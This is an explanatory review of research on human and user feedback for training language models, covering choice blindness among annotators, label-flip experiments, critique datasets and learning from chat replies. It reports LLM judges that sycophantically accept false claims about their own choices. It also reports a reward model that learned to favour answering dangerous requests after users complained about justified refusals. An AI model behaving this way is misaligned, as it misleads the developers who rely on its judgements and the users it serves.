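| Justification | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the swap | 18 | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Fits the original answer ("Recall") | 69 | 34.5% | Praise for details about Columbus that only the original answer contained |
| Fits the swapped answer ("Accepted") | 42 | 21.0% | Praise for a list of steps that only the swapped answer contained |
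| Fits either answer ("Generic") | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

Only the 42 accepted cases clearly show participants inventing reasons for an answer they had rejected. The recall group was larger, which suggests that many participants remembered something about the answer they had chosen. Some may have typed a reason they already had in mind without reading the page, which would explain why they missed the swap. In that case, the reason they typed may have been their real one. The generic justifications could come from people who had no clear reason or who wanted to finish quickly.

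Language models sorted the justifications, and Wu checked their work by hand. In a second review of the accepted group, 13 justifications changed category, so the boundaries between the groups are somewhat uncertain.

Some participants may also have noticed a swap without objecting. Eleven people made all 18 objections. Another nine never objected but described the manipulation in a final questionnaire, so 20 of the 50 showed some awareness of it. Wu argues that silent awareness makes no difference to a company, which sees only the recorded response. But it matters to psychologists, because a person who notices a swap and keeps quiet is not blind to it.

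The 95% confidence interval for the share of swaps that went unreported, 86% to 94%, was calculated as if all 200 swaps were independent. Each participant saw four, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Even so, most swaps clearly went unreported, since 39 of the 50 participants objected to none of theirs.

The design made the swaps easy to miss. Participants saw only one answer on the justification page, with no letter to identify it, while professional annotation software often keeps both answers in view. Participants' choices also matched the dataset's original labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so many of the pairs may have been close in quality or the participants careless. Wu acknowledges that professional annotators might notice swaps at a different rate, and that having to write a justification could make people more or less likely to notice them.

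### The choice came before the swap

Wu writes that people who notice a swap but don't object still "produce the same corrupted training signal", but participants in the experiment made each choice before the page displayed the wrong answer. A company that trained a reward model on those 200 choices would therefore have used the answers people picked. The swaps could have misled only a company that trained on the written reasons.

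A swap would corrupt the label only if something, such as a software fault, replaced the recorded choice. Wu mentions one such fault, a scoring bug in the widely used dataset UltraFeedback. Correcting it changed which answer the ratings favoured in nearly half of the examples. Someone found the bug by manual inspection months after the dataset's release. Wu's experiment suggests that asking raters to justify their recorded choices would be a poor way to find such a bug, since most would defend the wrong answer or write something that fits either one.

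The experiment may still provide indirect evidence about the choices, since someone who readily defends either answer may have only a weak preference between them. But missing a swap is mainly a failure to remember or check what one chose, and a person could miss every swap yet make the same choices again next week. Repeating the comparison directly tests whether people choose the same way again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters repeated 68% of their choices after three days.

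Wu also cites studies in which swaps changed people's later preferences, including how they intended to vote. Ordinary annotation involves no deliberate swaps, so the more realistic concern is that writing reasons changes what raters choose. Wu recommends having raters state their criteria before they choose. This might make judgements more consistent, but Wilson and Schooler's results suggest that it could also change them, possibly for the worse.

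### Flipping labels on purpose

To find out how much wrong labels matter, Wu randomly reversed some of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models on the altered data. The models had 86 million and 2 billion parameters, both small by current standards. Wu measured how often each model preferred the right answer in 8,552 test pairs with unaltered labels, and the reward margin, the average amount by which the right answer outscored the wrong one.

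Flipping 16.3% of the labels halved the smaller model's margin, and flipping 32.6% halved the larger one's. Accuracy fell much more slowly. The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain the difference. Suppose 90% of the original labels favour answer A over answer B. The table shows how random flips would change the score gap between the two answers, alongside the accuracy loss Wu measured in the smaller model.

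| Labels flipped | Labels favouring A (example) | Score gap (example) | Accuracy lost (Wu's smaller model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | – |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

In the example, flipping about 19% of the labels halves the gap, but A still scores higher until half are flipped. The gap should shrink when labels are noisier, because it reflects how raters split. If every gap shrank by half, the same answers would still score highest. In reinforcement learning, a developer could get the same result by also halving the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

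The margin therefore exaggerates the damage, though accuracy can understate it. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model changed its verdict on 11% of test pairs, but most of these changes cancelled out in the accuracy score because some corrected earlier mistakes. Wu's abstract describes accuracy as "virtually unchanged" even when the margin has halved, which is too strong for the higher flip rates. When trained on the original labels, the smaller model was right about 67% of the time, 17 points better than guessing. With 30% of labels flipped, it lost about a quarter of that advantage.

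Wu next used the reward models to choose among up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the chosen answers with the reward model trained on unflipped labels. Models trained on more flipped labels chose worse answers. With 50% of labels flipped, they did no better than random choice, although the scores they gave their chosen answers kept rising as the number of answers increased. Both results are unsurprising, because labels flipped half the time contain no information about which answer is better, and the highest of 64 scores will usually be higher than the highest of two even if the scores are random. But a developer who watched only the model's own scores would see what looked like improvement.

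The damage depended heavily on which labels were wrong. Both models lost nearly all their signal when Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, but kept most of it when Wu flipped the 30% with the largest margins. The smaller model's ranking changed on 40% of test pairs in the first case and 23% in the second.

This is odd. Under Bradley-Terry, a wrong label on a clear pair causes a stronger correction than one on a close pair, so we might expect flips on clear pairs to do more harm. Wu doesn't explain how the margins of the training pairs were measured, which makes the result hard to interpret. If it holds up, developers should worry most about errors on close pairs, where raters are also most likely to contradict themselves.

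Wu argues that close pairs are also where choice blindness is most common, but the evidence comes from LLM judges, not from the 50 participants. In the face experiment, people missed swaps between dissimilar faces about as often as swaps between similar ones. Choice blindness doesn't produce random flips, so neither the 91% nor the 21% of accepted justifications can be used as an error rate in these tests.

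### LLM judges told they had chosen the other answer

Wu also tested whether LLM judges would be more reliable, using 15 models that are now mostly outdated. Each judge chose between two answers and explained its choice. Wu then calmly told the judge that it had preferred the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine of the models went along with the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so 4% to 33% of the time.

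The judges had an advantage over the human participants, because their original choice and reasoning remained in the conversation. When Wu had them give their choice without reasoning, four of the 15 accepted the false attribution significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Most of the judges also switched when Wu stated their choice correctly but said the other answer was much better, and the median judge did so 91.4% of the time. That is sycophancy rather than choice blindness, but it also makes the written reason a poor guide to the original judgement.

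### False about the rater, true about the answer

In a rationale, a rater usually makes a claim about themselves and a claim about the answer, and either can be true without the other. The morning-star participant falsely implied that a comparison with the moon and the sun had decided their choice. They also said the displayed answer's information was accurate, which was largely true. Wu calls that answer factually wrong, but Lucifer was a Roman name for Venus as the morning star, and Venus is the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The answer's main fault was that it didn't explain the name.

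To correct an answer, a developer needs the rater's claim about what is wrong with it, which someone else can check. If a rater writes that a program fails on an empty list, a colleague can test it on one. If it fails, the repair is the same whether or not this was the rater's real reason for rejecting the program.

Written reasons can mislead a developer who wants to learn what people value. One of Wu's participants praised a clear list of steps in the displayed answer, although the answer they had chosen contained no such list. The description was accurate, but a developer who inferred from it that the participant had preferred the answer with the list would have the result backwards.

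Even accurate claims about an answer can be one-sided. People who think they are defending their own choice tend to mention its merits and leave out its faults, which is how Wu's participants came to praise answers they had just rejected. A developer can reduce this problem by asking for a critique of each answer instead of a defence of the preferred one. Some claims are also inaccurate. The pairs of stockings were identical, so any claim that one was better made was false both about the stockings and about why the shopper chose them.

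### Critiques that another person has to use

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a large training dataset from such critiques. More than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries wrote comments of two to ten sentences on models' answers to general, scientific, programming and multilingual prompts. Annotators for the scientific and programming prompts needed relevant qualifications, and nobody was allowed to use a language model. Unlike Wu's participants, the annotators could look back at both answers before finishing.

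Each critique had to begin by stating how helpful the answer was, from "not" to "perfectly". Putting the verdict first may encourage annotators to look for reasons that fit it. But three to five people assessed each answer, and Nvidia kept the three assessments whose verdicts agreed most closely.

Other annotators then edited the answers according to the critiques. This is a useful test of a critique, because an editor can't do much with "Good response. I like it" or with a complaint about something that isn't in the answer. At first, many editors ignored the critiques and made the changes they thought necessary, so the team had some of the edits redone and used the bad ones as examples of what a model should avoid.

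Nvidia trained one model to write critiques and another to edit answers in response to them. The team used both to revise answers from an existing model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, and had LLM judges score the revised answers on three sets of prompts. To find out how much the critiques contributed, the team also trained an editor on the same edits without the critiques. The table compares the two editors before any reinforcement learning.

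| | AlpacaEval (easiest) | MT Bench | Arena Hard (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 57.6 | 8.98 | 85.0 |
| Edited without critiques | 67.4 | 9.14 | 84.5 |
| Edited with critiques | 64.4 | 9.12 | 86.4 |

Editing helped on the easier prompts, but critiques didn't add to the gain. On the hardest prompts, the editor with critiques scored 1.9 points higher than the one without. Wang and colleagues conclude that feedback helps mainly with difficult tasks. That is plausible, because a general instruction to improve an answer doesn't show where the bug is in a long program. But the 95% confidence interval around each Arena Hard score is about 1.5 points either way, so chance could explain some or all of the advantage.

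Reinforcement learning raised the full system to 87.0 on Arena Hard, and using more critiques and draft answers raised it to 91.0. Generating 16 answers without critiques or edits and picking the best with the same reward model gave 88.5. The two methods generated a similar amount of text, so comparing them is fairer than comparing the full system with the original model's single answer. Nvidia's headline score of 92.7 also depended on a newer model to pick the best answer.

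The team had people check the improvement on a small sample of general questions. In 44 valid comparisons with the original model, they judged the new answer better in 16, about the same in 21 and worse in seven. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to seven would occur about 9% of the time. People also compared the new answer with a single original answer rather than the best of 16, so the results can't show how much of any improvement came from the critiques.

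Even the trained critic often described an answer's quality without suggesting how to improve it, and the team had to generate about four critiques to get one with usable criticism. Wu's generic justifications, which people wrote, had the same weakness.

### Learning to judge from written reasons

Critiques have given less encouraging results for training reward models than for repairing answers. Training a reward model comes closer to requiring that critiques explain someone's preference, which repairing an answer doesn't require. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators also wrote down why they preferred one answer to the other. Wang and colleagues trained one version of a model to write such a reason and then name the better answer, and another to name only the better answer.

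| Model's output | RewardBench overall | Difficult chat questions | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full written reason, then a verdict | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| Verdict only | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| Standard Bradley-Terry score | 91.5 | 80.3 | 97.9 |

Writing reasons may have helped slightly on difficult chat questions, but it was associated with much worse results in mathematics and code. The model may have learned to write plausible reasons without learning to check the answers, and then reached wrong verdicts because its reasons overlooked errors. If annotators wrote their reasons after deciding, they may also have left out the checks behind their decisions.

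*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, examines how much information critiques add to a choice. In its analysis of HelpSteer3 data, one annotator's choice held most of the available information about which answer the majority preferred, and scores and written reasons added only a little. This result is partly due to the test's design, because each annotator's choice also counted as a vote in determining the majority.

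The written reasons did show how strongly annotators preferred an answer. They provided about 0.89 bits of information about the strength of the preference beyond what the choice alone revealed, compared with roughly zero when the researchers shuffled the reasons among annotators. But part of this information may come from annotators stating the strength outright, with phrases such as "slightly better", so it isn't good evidence that their explanations are accurate.

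Nvidia has since tried to extract the more dependable parts of its critiques. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn each HelpSteer3 critique into yes-or-no judgements on specific qualities. A critique of a program might yield a yes for "follows the user's requirements" and a no for "includes inline comments". The model had to quote the part of the critique that supported each judgement. The team discarded judgements whose quotations didn't match the critique and those about qualities that an answer only partly had.

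The strictest filter kept a judgement only if the other annotators of the same answer had mentioned a similar quality. Another model compared the wording, so that "accuracy" could match "correctness". Roughly 100,000 of about 1.2 million extracted judgements remained after all the filters. Nvidia then trained reward models to decide whether an answer had a given quality, such as clarity.

Wang and colleagues report that these models can outperform Bradley-Terry models trained on matched data. The best scores were 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, two tests that mostly measure whether a model recognises correct answers. Developers can also choose which quality to reward, which a single overall score doesn't allow. These gains suggest that heavily filtered written feedback can improve a reward model, even though directly imitating written reasons did not.

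Three volunteers checked a sample of 126 extracted judgements, and a majority of them supported 88.9% of the sample. They checked whether each judgement matched the critique, but not whether the critique was right about the answer. Agreement between annotators is some evidence that a critique is right, particularly for easily verified claims, such as that code lacks comments. It is less convincing for vaguer claims. Updike's readers, for example, overwhelmingly but wrongly agreed that the passage about the crib had made the scene more moving.

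The filter also keeps general qualities more often than specific faults. The most common words in the remaining judgements were "clarity", "accuracy" and "relevance", and more than half of the distinct qualities were single words. If three annotators each find a different bug in a program, they may all agree that it lacks correctness, but the filter removes the location of each bug from the training data. A fault that only one careful annotator notices may disappear altogether. Wang and colleagues accept losing some correct judgements because they started with plenty and wanted to avoid training on wrong ones.

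## Learning from what users say next

Nvidia had to pay people to write critiques, but users often complain, correct the model or thank it in their next message without being asked. Researchers call this naturally occurring feedback. It is already in the chat logs, and it can include a reason as well as a verdict. But users wrote these messages because they wanted a better answer, rather than to improve the model, so a developer has to find the feedback, decide whether the user was right, and work out whether other users would want the same change.

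### Five kinds of reply

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) sort such replies into five categories in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*. In the table's examples, which are based on theirs, a model has named Sydney as the capital of Australia. The last column shows how often each category occurred in 223 conversations that one of the researchers read from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats.

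| Category | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | "Which Australian city is the seat of government?" | 37 |
| Make aware with correction | "No, it's Canberra." | 18 |
| Make aware without correction | "That's incorrect." | 13 |
| Ask for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Positive feedback (after a better answer) | "Thank you!" | 9 |

These 101 cases came from 77 of the 223 conversations, or 35%, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues summarise as about 30%. The figure covers only conversations long enough to contain a reply, about a third of the million chats, so the share of all chats would be nearer 12%. It also counts conversations, so it can't be compared directly with the 1 to 3% of users who are said to press a thumb.

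How common the feedback looks depends heavily on what counts. Three teams examined WildChat, a public collection of chats whose users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their logs:

- Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, found that 17% of follow-up messages were negative, 1% positive and 82% neutral.
- Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a study from Meta, give figures that work out at about 38% of follow-up messages.
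- Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found feedback in 30 of 34 first replies.

The last sample is tiny, but how feedback is defined probably matters more. Liu and colleagues treat "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback because the first plot evidently lacked something the user wanted, though someone else could reasonably call it a new request.

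Automatic extraction adds more uncertainty. Don-Yehiya and colleagues described the five categories to Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, and had it pick out the matching passages. In the conversations they had read, it flagged 134 passages, of which only 58 were right, and missed 43 of the 101 real cases. Some of its mistakes were debatable. One user asked how the model worked and then wrote "Can I make you on my own computer?", which Mixtral labelled as a sign that the first answer had left something out. The method produced about 174,000 examples from the whole collection. At the same error rate, about 75,000 of them would be genuine.

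The team then fine-tuned three small models on 8,448 answers that users had praised. A human annotator preferred the fine-tuned models' answers to the original models' answers in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. This is weak evidence that the feedback was useful, because the original models had only been pretrained, and almost any fine-tuning on reasonable chat answers would have improved them.

### Rewriting answers with and without the complaint

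Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint helps, or only the fact that the user complained. They took conversations in which a user had complained and had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write two new answers for each. It wrote one from the request, the old answer and the complaint, and the other from the request alone.

A reward model then compared the two new answers on the LMSYS conversations. With only the original request as context, it scored the answer based on the complaint higher 19% of the time. This isn't very surprising, since a change nobody has yet asked for can look like a fault. When the context also included the complaint, that answer still scored higher only 48% of the time, which is harder to explain.

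The team next trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 new answers of each kind. They tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and on 500 longer, more complex requests from real users in WildBench. GPT-4 scored the models' answers. In each cell, the first score is for training on answers written from scratch and the second is for training on answers that used the complaint.

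| Source of conversations and model trained | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of four cases on the short questions and hurt in all four on the long ones. On WildBench, Vicuna fell below the 26.0 it had scored before any of this training.

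One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, and a model trained to guess at unstated wishes follows instructions less closely. This is plausible because the revised answer becomes the training target for the *first* request, before the user has complained. When a user asks for a plot and then for axis labels, the model learns to label axes without being told, which is useful. But the model also learns from one user's request for a sadder ending to write sad endings for people who never wanted them.

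The study's closest equivalent to thumbs ratings was training with KTO, which taught models to favour answers users had praised and avoid those they had complained about, without using what the users wrote. Vicuna hardly changed on MT-Bench and got worse on WildBench. Mistral improved on MT-Bench, but improved on WildBench only when the conversations came from WildChat. KTO didn't have a stronger model writing new answers for it, so these results aren't a fair comparison between thumbs and written complaints.

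### Errors planted on purpose

In September 2026, the team that had proposed the five categories replied that the fault lay in the evaluation. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in answers so that they would know exactly what needed fixing. They started with the answers of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to 500 difficult prompts, mainly about programming and mathematics. Gemini 3 Flash then spoiled each answer in four ways, making 2,000 in all:

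- It reversed a cause and its effect.
- It left out a crucial detail. A database command that deleted inactive accounts, for example, lost the condition that limited it to inactive ones and would have deleted them all.
- It swapped one name for another, such as one programming library for a different one.
- It reversed a piece of logic, so that an installation went ahead only if the user was *not* an administrator.

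Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a short, casual complaint about each error, in the style of someone typing on a phone. It and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then revised the spoiled answers with and without the complaint. Even without a complaint, the models were instructed to look for gaps and inaccuracies. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the correct fix and judged whether each revision had made it.

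With the complaint, the large model fixed 95.6% of errors, up from 86.3% without it. The paper's figures for the small model are inconsistent, with a rise from 42.7% to 77.9% in the text and from 49.2% to 80.8% in the tables. Both sets of figures show a gain of more than 30 percentage points.

Telling a model how to fix an error should help it fix the error. The more interesting test used weaker complaints, because a bare "wrong" carries about as much information as a thumbs down. The figures in the table come from the paper's tables.

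| What the complaint contains | Example | Fixed by large model | Fixed by small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No complaint | – | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that the answer is wrong | "Nope." | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | "Check your if statement." | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | "It should be True, not False." | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For both models, a full correction produced roughly three times the gain of a bare "wrong". For the small model, more than half of the extra gain came from the last step, when the user supplied the solution. So written feedback helps a good deal more than a thumbs-down alone, at least when a model is repairing one answer, but many real complaints don't include a solution.

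The two middle rows are less certain than the others because they come from only 400 of the spoiled answers per level. On that smaller set, the large model fixed 81.7% with no complaint, 84.9% with a bare "wrong" and 90.9% when the complaint named the problem. The order is the same, but the step from a bare "wrong" to a named problem is bigger. A bare "wrong" made the large model slightly worse at repairing reversed causes (79.6% against 84.8%), though this may be chance.

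The simulated users also had the advantage over real ones of being nearly always right. Every answer contained a planted error, and people who checked 64 of them agreed that 92% were wrong. The experiment didn't test complaints about good answers, so it can't show how often such complaints would lead a model to spoil them.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. The large model resolved 89% of them when it was shown the complaint and 70% when it wasn't, and the small one resolved 53% and 26%. The measurement behind these gains is much weaker than for planted errors, though the gains look just as good. The judge's verdicts agreed well with a human check on planted errors, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, but kappa was only 0.24 on 63 real complaints. The judge can't tell from a complaint such as "That's incorrect" what a correct answer would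 look like, and the researchers call the measure an approximation. The measure also credits a revision for addressing the complaint, which favours the model that was shown it, whether or not the answer got better.

### The judge that chose the unfixed answer

To find out why other researchers hadn't noticed that complaints help this much, Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed Gemini 3.1 Pro both revisions of each spoiled answer, but not the complaint, and asked which was better. Of the large model's revisions, Gemini preferred the one made without the complaint in 37.8% of cases and the one made with it in 27.2%, and called the rest ties.

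That isn't necessarily a mistake, because the large model usually fixed the error with or without the complaint, and the revision made without it may have improved something else. The team therefore looked at just the pairs in which only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the error.

| | Pairs | Judge chose the fixed answer | Judge chose the unfixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% |
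| Planted errors, small model | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% |
| Real complaints, large model | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% |
| Real complaints, small model | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% |

I would put little weight on the last two rows, if only because "fixed" in them depends on the verdicts with a kappa of 0.24. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be correct.

The first row is harder to dismiss. When the same kind of judge saw the original and spoiled answers side by side, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time for every type of error. Those two texts were identical except for the error, so comparing them exposed it. Two revisions differ throughout, and a single reversed condition is easy to miss among changes of wording and layout. The researchers found that revisions made with a complaint contained more changes of substance and fewer of style, and concluded that the judge was rewarding polish.

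They also suspect that a judge tends to miss errors it couldn't have fixed alone. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by the small model, where only one revision had fixed the error. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error with or without a complaint, and 72.2% when it had needed the complaint. If they are right, a developer who relies on a judge about as capable as the model will undervalue the complaints that tell the model something new. But some errors may be hard for any model to spot, which could explain the gap without a shared blind spot. In a smaller trial with revisions by another open model, GPT-OSS-20B, the judge chose the fixed answer 95.2% of the time, so the problem isn't universal.

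### How much of the dispute this settles

The reply explains only part of what Liu and colleagues found. A judge that can't see the complaint may well miss the repair, which could help explain the 19%. This doesn't explain the 48% as easily, because there the reward model was given the complaint.

Another difference is that Liu and colleagues compared the complaint with a fresh answer from a stronger model, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared it with a second attempt at the same flawed answer. A rewrite of a weak model's answer may keep that answer's other faults, so a fresh answer could be better overall even if the complaint was accurate and useful. When the old answer was good apart from one error, as with o3's, there is much less to gain from starting again.

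The reply also tests only revisions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training but did not train a model. The losses on WildBench could come from a judge that misses repairs in long answers, or from models that had learned to add things nobody asked for. Human judges could in principle decide between the two, but when the researchers tried a small human comparison of their own pairs, they found it too difficult to do reliably because the answers were long and often required specialist knowledge.

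### Meta's two methods

Jin and colleagues at Meta got more encouraging results when they trained models on user conversations. In both of the methods they developed, a language model first uses a person's past conversations to write a persona, a short summary of what that person seems to like.

In the first method, rewrites, the model revises an answer when a user's message contains feedback on it. The revised and original answers form a pair, with the revision marked as better, and the model trains on these pairs with DPO, with the user's persona included in the input. The second method, persona-based rewards, doesn't require feedback from the user. The model writes 64 answers to a request, an existing reward model scores them based on the persona, and the best and worst form a pair. For a user who often asks for statistics, the better answers would include statistics.

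The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is old and small by current standards. To test it, the team set aside the last five conversations of each of 100 WildChat users and had o3 compare the model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The table shows how often o3 preferred the model's answer.

| Training | Personalisation | Following instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.5% |
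| Rewrites that ignore the user's feedback | 52.5% | 41.3% | 46.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the feedback | 54.6% | 45.5% | 52.0% |
| Rewards that ignore the persona | 52.7% | 43.3% | 47.9% |
| Persona-based rewards | 61.0% | 46.8% | 51.3% |

Rewrites guided by user feedback raised the overall figure by 19.5 points, while rewrites that ignored the feedback raised it by 13.8, so the feedback itself added about 6 points. On AlpacaEval, a general test without any user history, the feedback made almost no difference (35.2% with it, 34.7% without). Personas made the clearest difference to personalisation.

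Ten people also made 50 comparisons each between answers, and preferred the two trained models to the original Llama 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. This confirms that training helped, but gives little indication of how much the users' words contributed. The participants were also judging on behalf of strangers.

Unlike Liu and colleagues, Jin and colleagues at Meta found that using the feedback worked better than starting from scratch. Filtering may be the reason. They discarded low-quality prompts and any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original. Without this filtering, the gain on the user test shrank from about 23 points to 2.5. The raw conversations therefore added little on their own, and the filtering relied on a reward model trained on more conventional feedback.

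To avoid training Llama on ChatGPT's words, the team kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new answers to fit around them. The feedback in the training data was therefore originally about ChatGPT's answers, not Llama's.

The team also reports a gain in reasoning, from an average of 26.5% to 31.8% across four tests. The feedback came from simulated users who pointed out the wrong step in a mathematical solution, because there was no public collection of real conversations of this kind. The result shows that a model can learn from such hints, but not that real users give them.

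### Training on the next message directly

Both of Meta's methods turn conversations into pairs first. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip this step. Their method relies on the fact that a model can often see what was wrong with its answer once it has read the user's reply. They show the model the reply in advance, labelled as a future message, and measure how the probability of each token in the old answer changes:

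signal for a token = log(probability with the reply / probability without it)

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the comma after YES had a probability of 0.6 before the model saw the complaint and 0.06 afterwards. The signal is log(0.06/0.6), or about −2.3, so training makes the comma much less likely. If the probability of YES itself rises from 0.7 to 0.8, its signal is about +0.13, and training barely changes it. A thumbs down would have counted against the whole answer, including the correct YES.

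A user reply unrelated to the answer should barely change the probabilities. When a user followed a request for an email with "What is 27*4?", the signals were close to zero. The developer therefore doesn't have to separate feedback from ordinary conversation, which the extraction methods did badly.

The gains on general tests were modest. The team trained Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 conversations from a curated part of WildChat that was rich in feedback, and separately on 14,000 picked at random.

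| Test | Before | Curated conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, mathematics and code | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains were small even on IFEval and MMLU-Pro, which have answers that a program can check, so the LLM judges that score AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard don't fully explain the small gains. The conversations were also old, with answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and a model might learn more from complaints about its own current mistakes.

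In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) do train on live use, continually updating a personal agent from the user's replies. Their system separates judgments of the agent's last action from directions about what to do instead. They describe the directions as richer but rarer, which fits the small share of outright corrections in the 2024 count.

### Personal wishes

A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is making a correction, which the five categories don't distinguish from pointing out a mistake. A model trained on that correction in the ordinary way would start giving everyone vegan recipes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who use this example in their 2026 paper, had Gemini 3 Flash decide whether acting on each real complaint would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. It kept 47.9% of the complaints. Human reviewers agreed with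 86.1% of a sample of its decisions, so some personal preferences probably got through.

If that share is typical, about half of all complaints shouldn't change the general model, but they can still help it adapt to particular users. Meta's personas let a model learn that vegan recipes suit people described as vegan. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) goes further in keeping each person's preferences separate. It describes a system that estimates from keywords in the next message whether the user is satisfied, and uses this to adjust which of that user's stored preferences it retrieves. Neither approach can easily distinguish a lasting preference from a passing one, since the person who wanted vegan pasta may only have had a vegan guest.

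Kleine Buening and colleagues showed how quickly a model can adapt to one user. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a small model beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons. When the user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new preference.

### Users who are wrong

Users also complain when the model is right. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model, WildReward, on 186,000 WildChat replies, sorted into four levels from rejection to explicit satisfaction. It did well against older reward models on questions designed to catch a preference for style over accuracy. But some of the negative labels came from users who had complained because the model correctly refused a dangerous request. A language model reviewed the negative labels and corrected 572 of this kind, about 0.3% of the data.

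Without those corrections, the smaller version of WildReward scored a justified refusal as the better answer only 28.5% of the time, instead of 90.4%. It had learned to favour answering almost anything, and it's alarming that so few labels could cause this. But the corrections also lowered its accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer was better, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

Praise can mislead in the same way. Liu and colleagues found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that users tended to praise a model for going along with improper requests. In the LMSYS data, many of those users were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and encouraged it when it began to comply.

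Refusals are at least easy to find, but a user's mistaken correction of a fact looks just like a valid one. None of these studies measures how common mistaken corrections are. A hypothetical example suggests that they will matter more as models improve. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 factual answers right, and users try to correct 80% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones. That makes 40 valid corrections and 19 mistaken ones, so about a third are mistaken. If a better model gets 990 right and users behave the same way, there are 8 valid corrections and about 20 mistaken ones, so most are mistaken.

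Models that follow users' directions closely are vulnerable to mistaken feedback. *Interactive Episodic Memory with User Feedback* (2026) describes a test of a system that searches long videos for a particular moment. When the researchers deliberately gave it wrong directions, it found the right moment less than 1% of the time. After three rounds of correct feedback, its success rate rose to 22.6%, about the same as if it had never been misled. But a user who sincerely believes a wrong answer won't give that correct feedback.

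Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. It learns from a reply to the extent that seeing the reply changes how the model would answer, so a model that is easily swayed would learn the most from people who are wrong. They suggest adding principles to the prompt containing the user's reply, so that the model can assess the feedback before learning from it, but they haven't tested this.

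## Learning from accepted and edited code

A user's next message may contain no feedback, but a programmer who sees a suggested line of code has to accept, change or ignore it. The company behind Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, trains its models on these reactions. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build that November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The company's posts about this training give results but not the data behind them, so every figure about it is the company's own.

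### A reward for pressing Tab

The Cursor Tab model predicts a programmer's next action whenever they type a character or move the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows its prediction, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. The number of accepted and rejected suggestions must be smaller, because many requests produce no suggestion.

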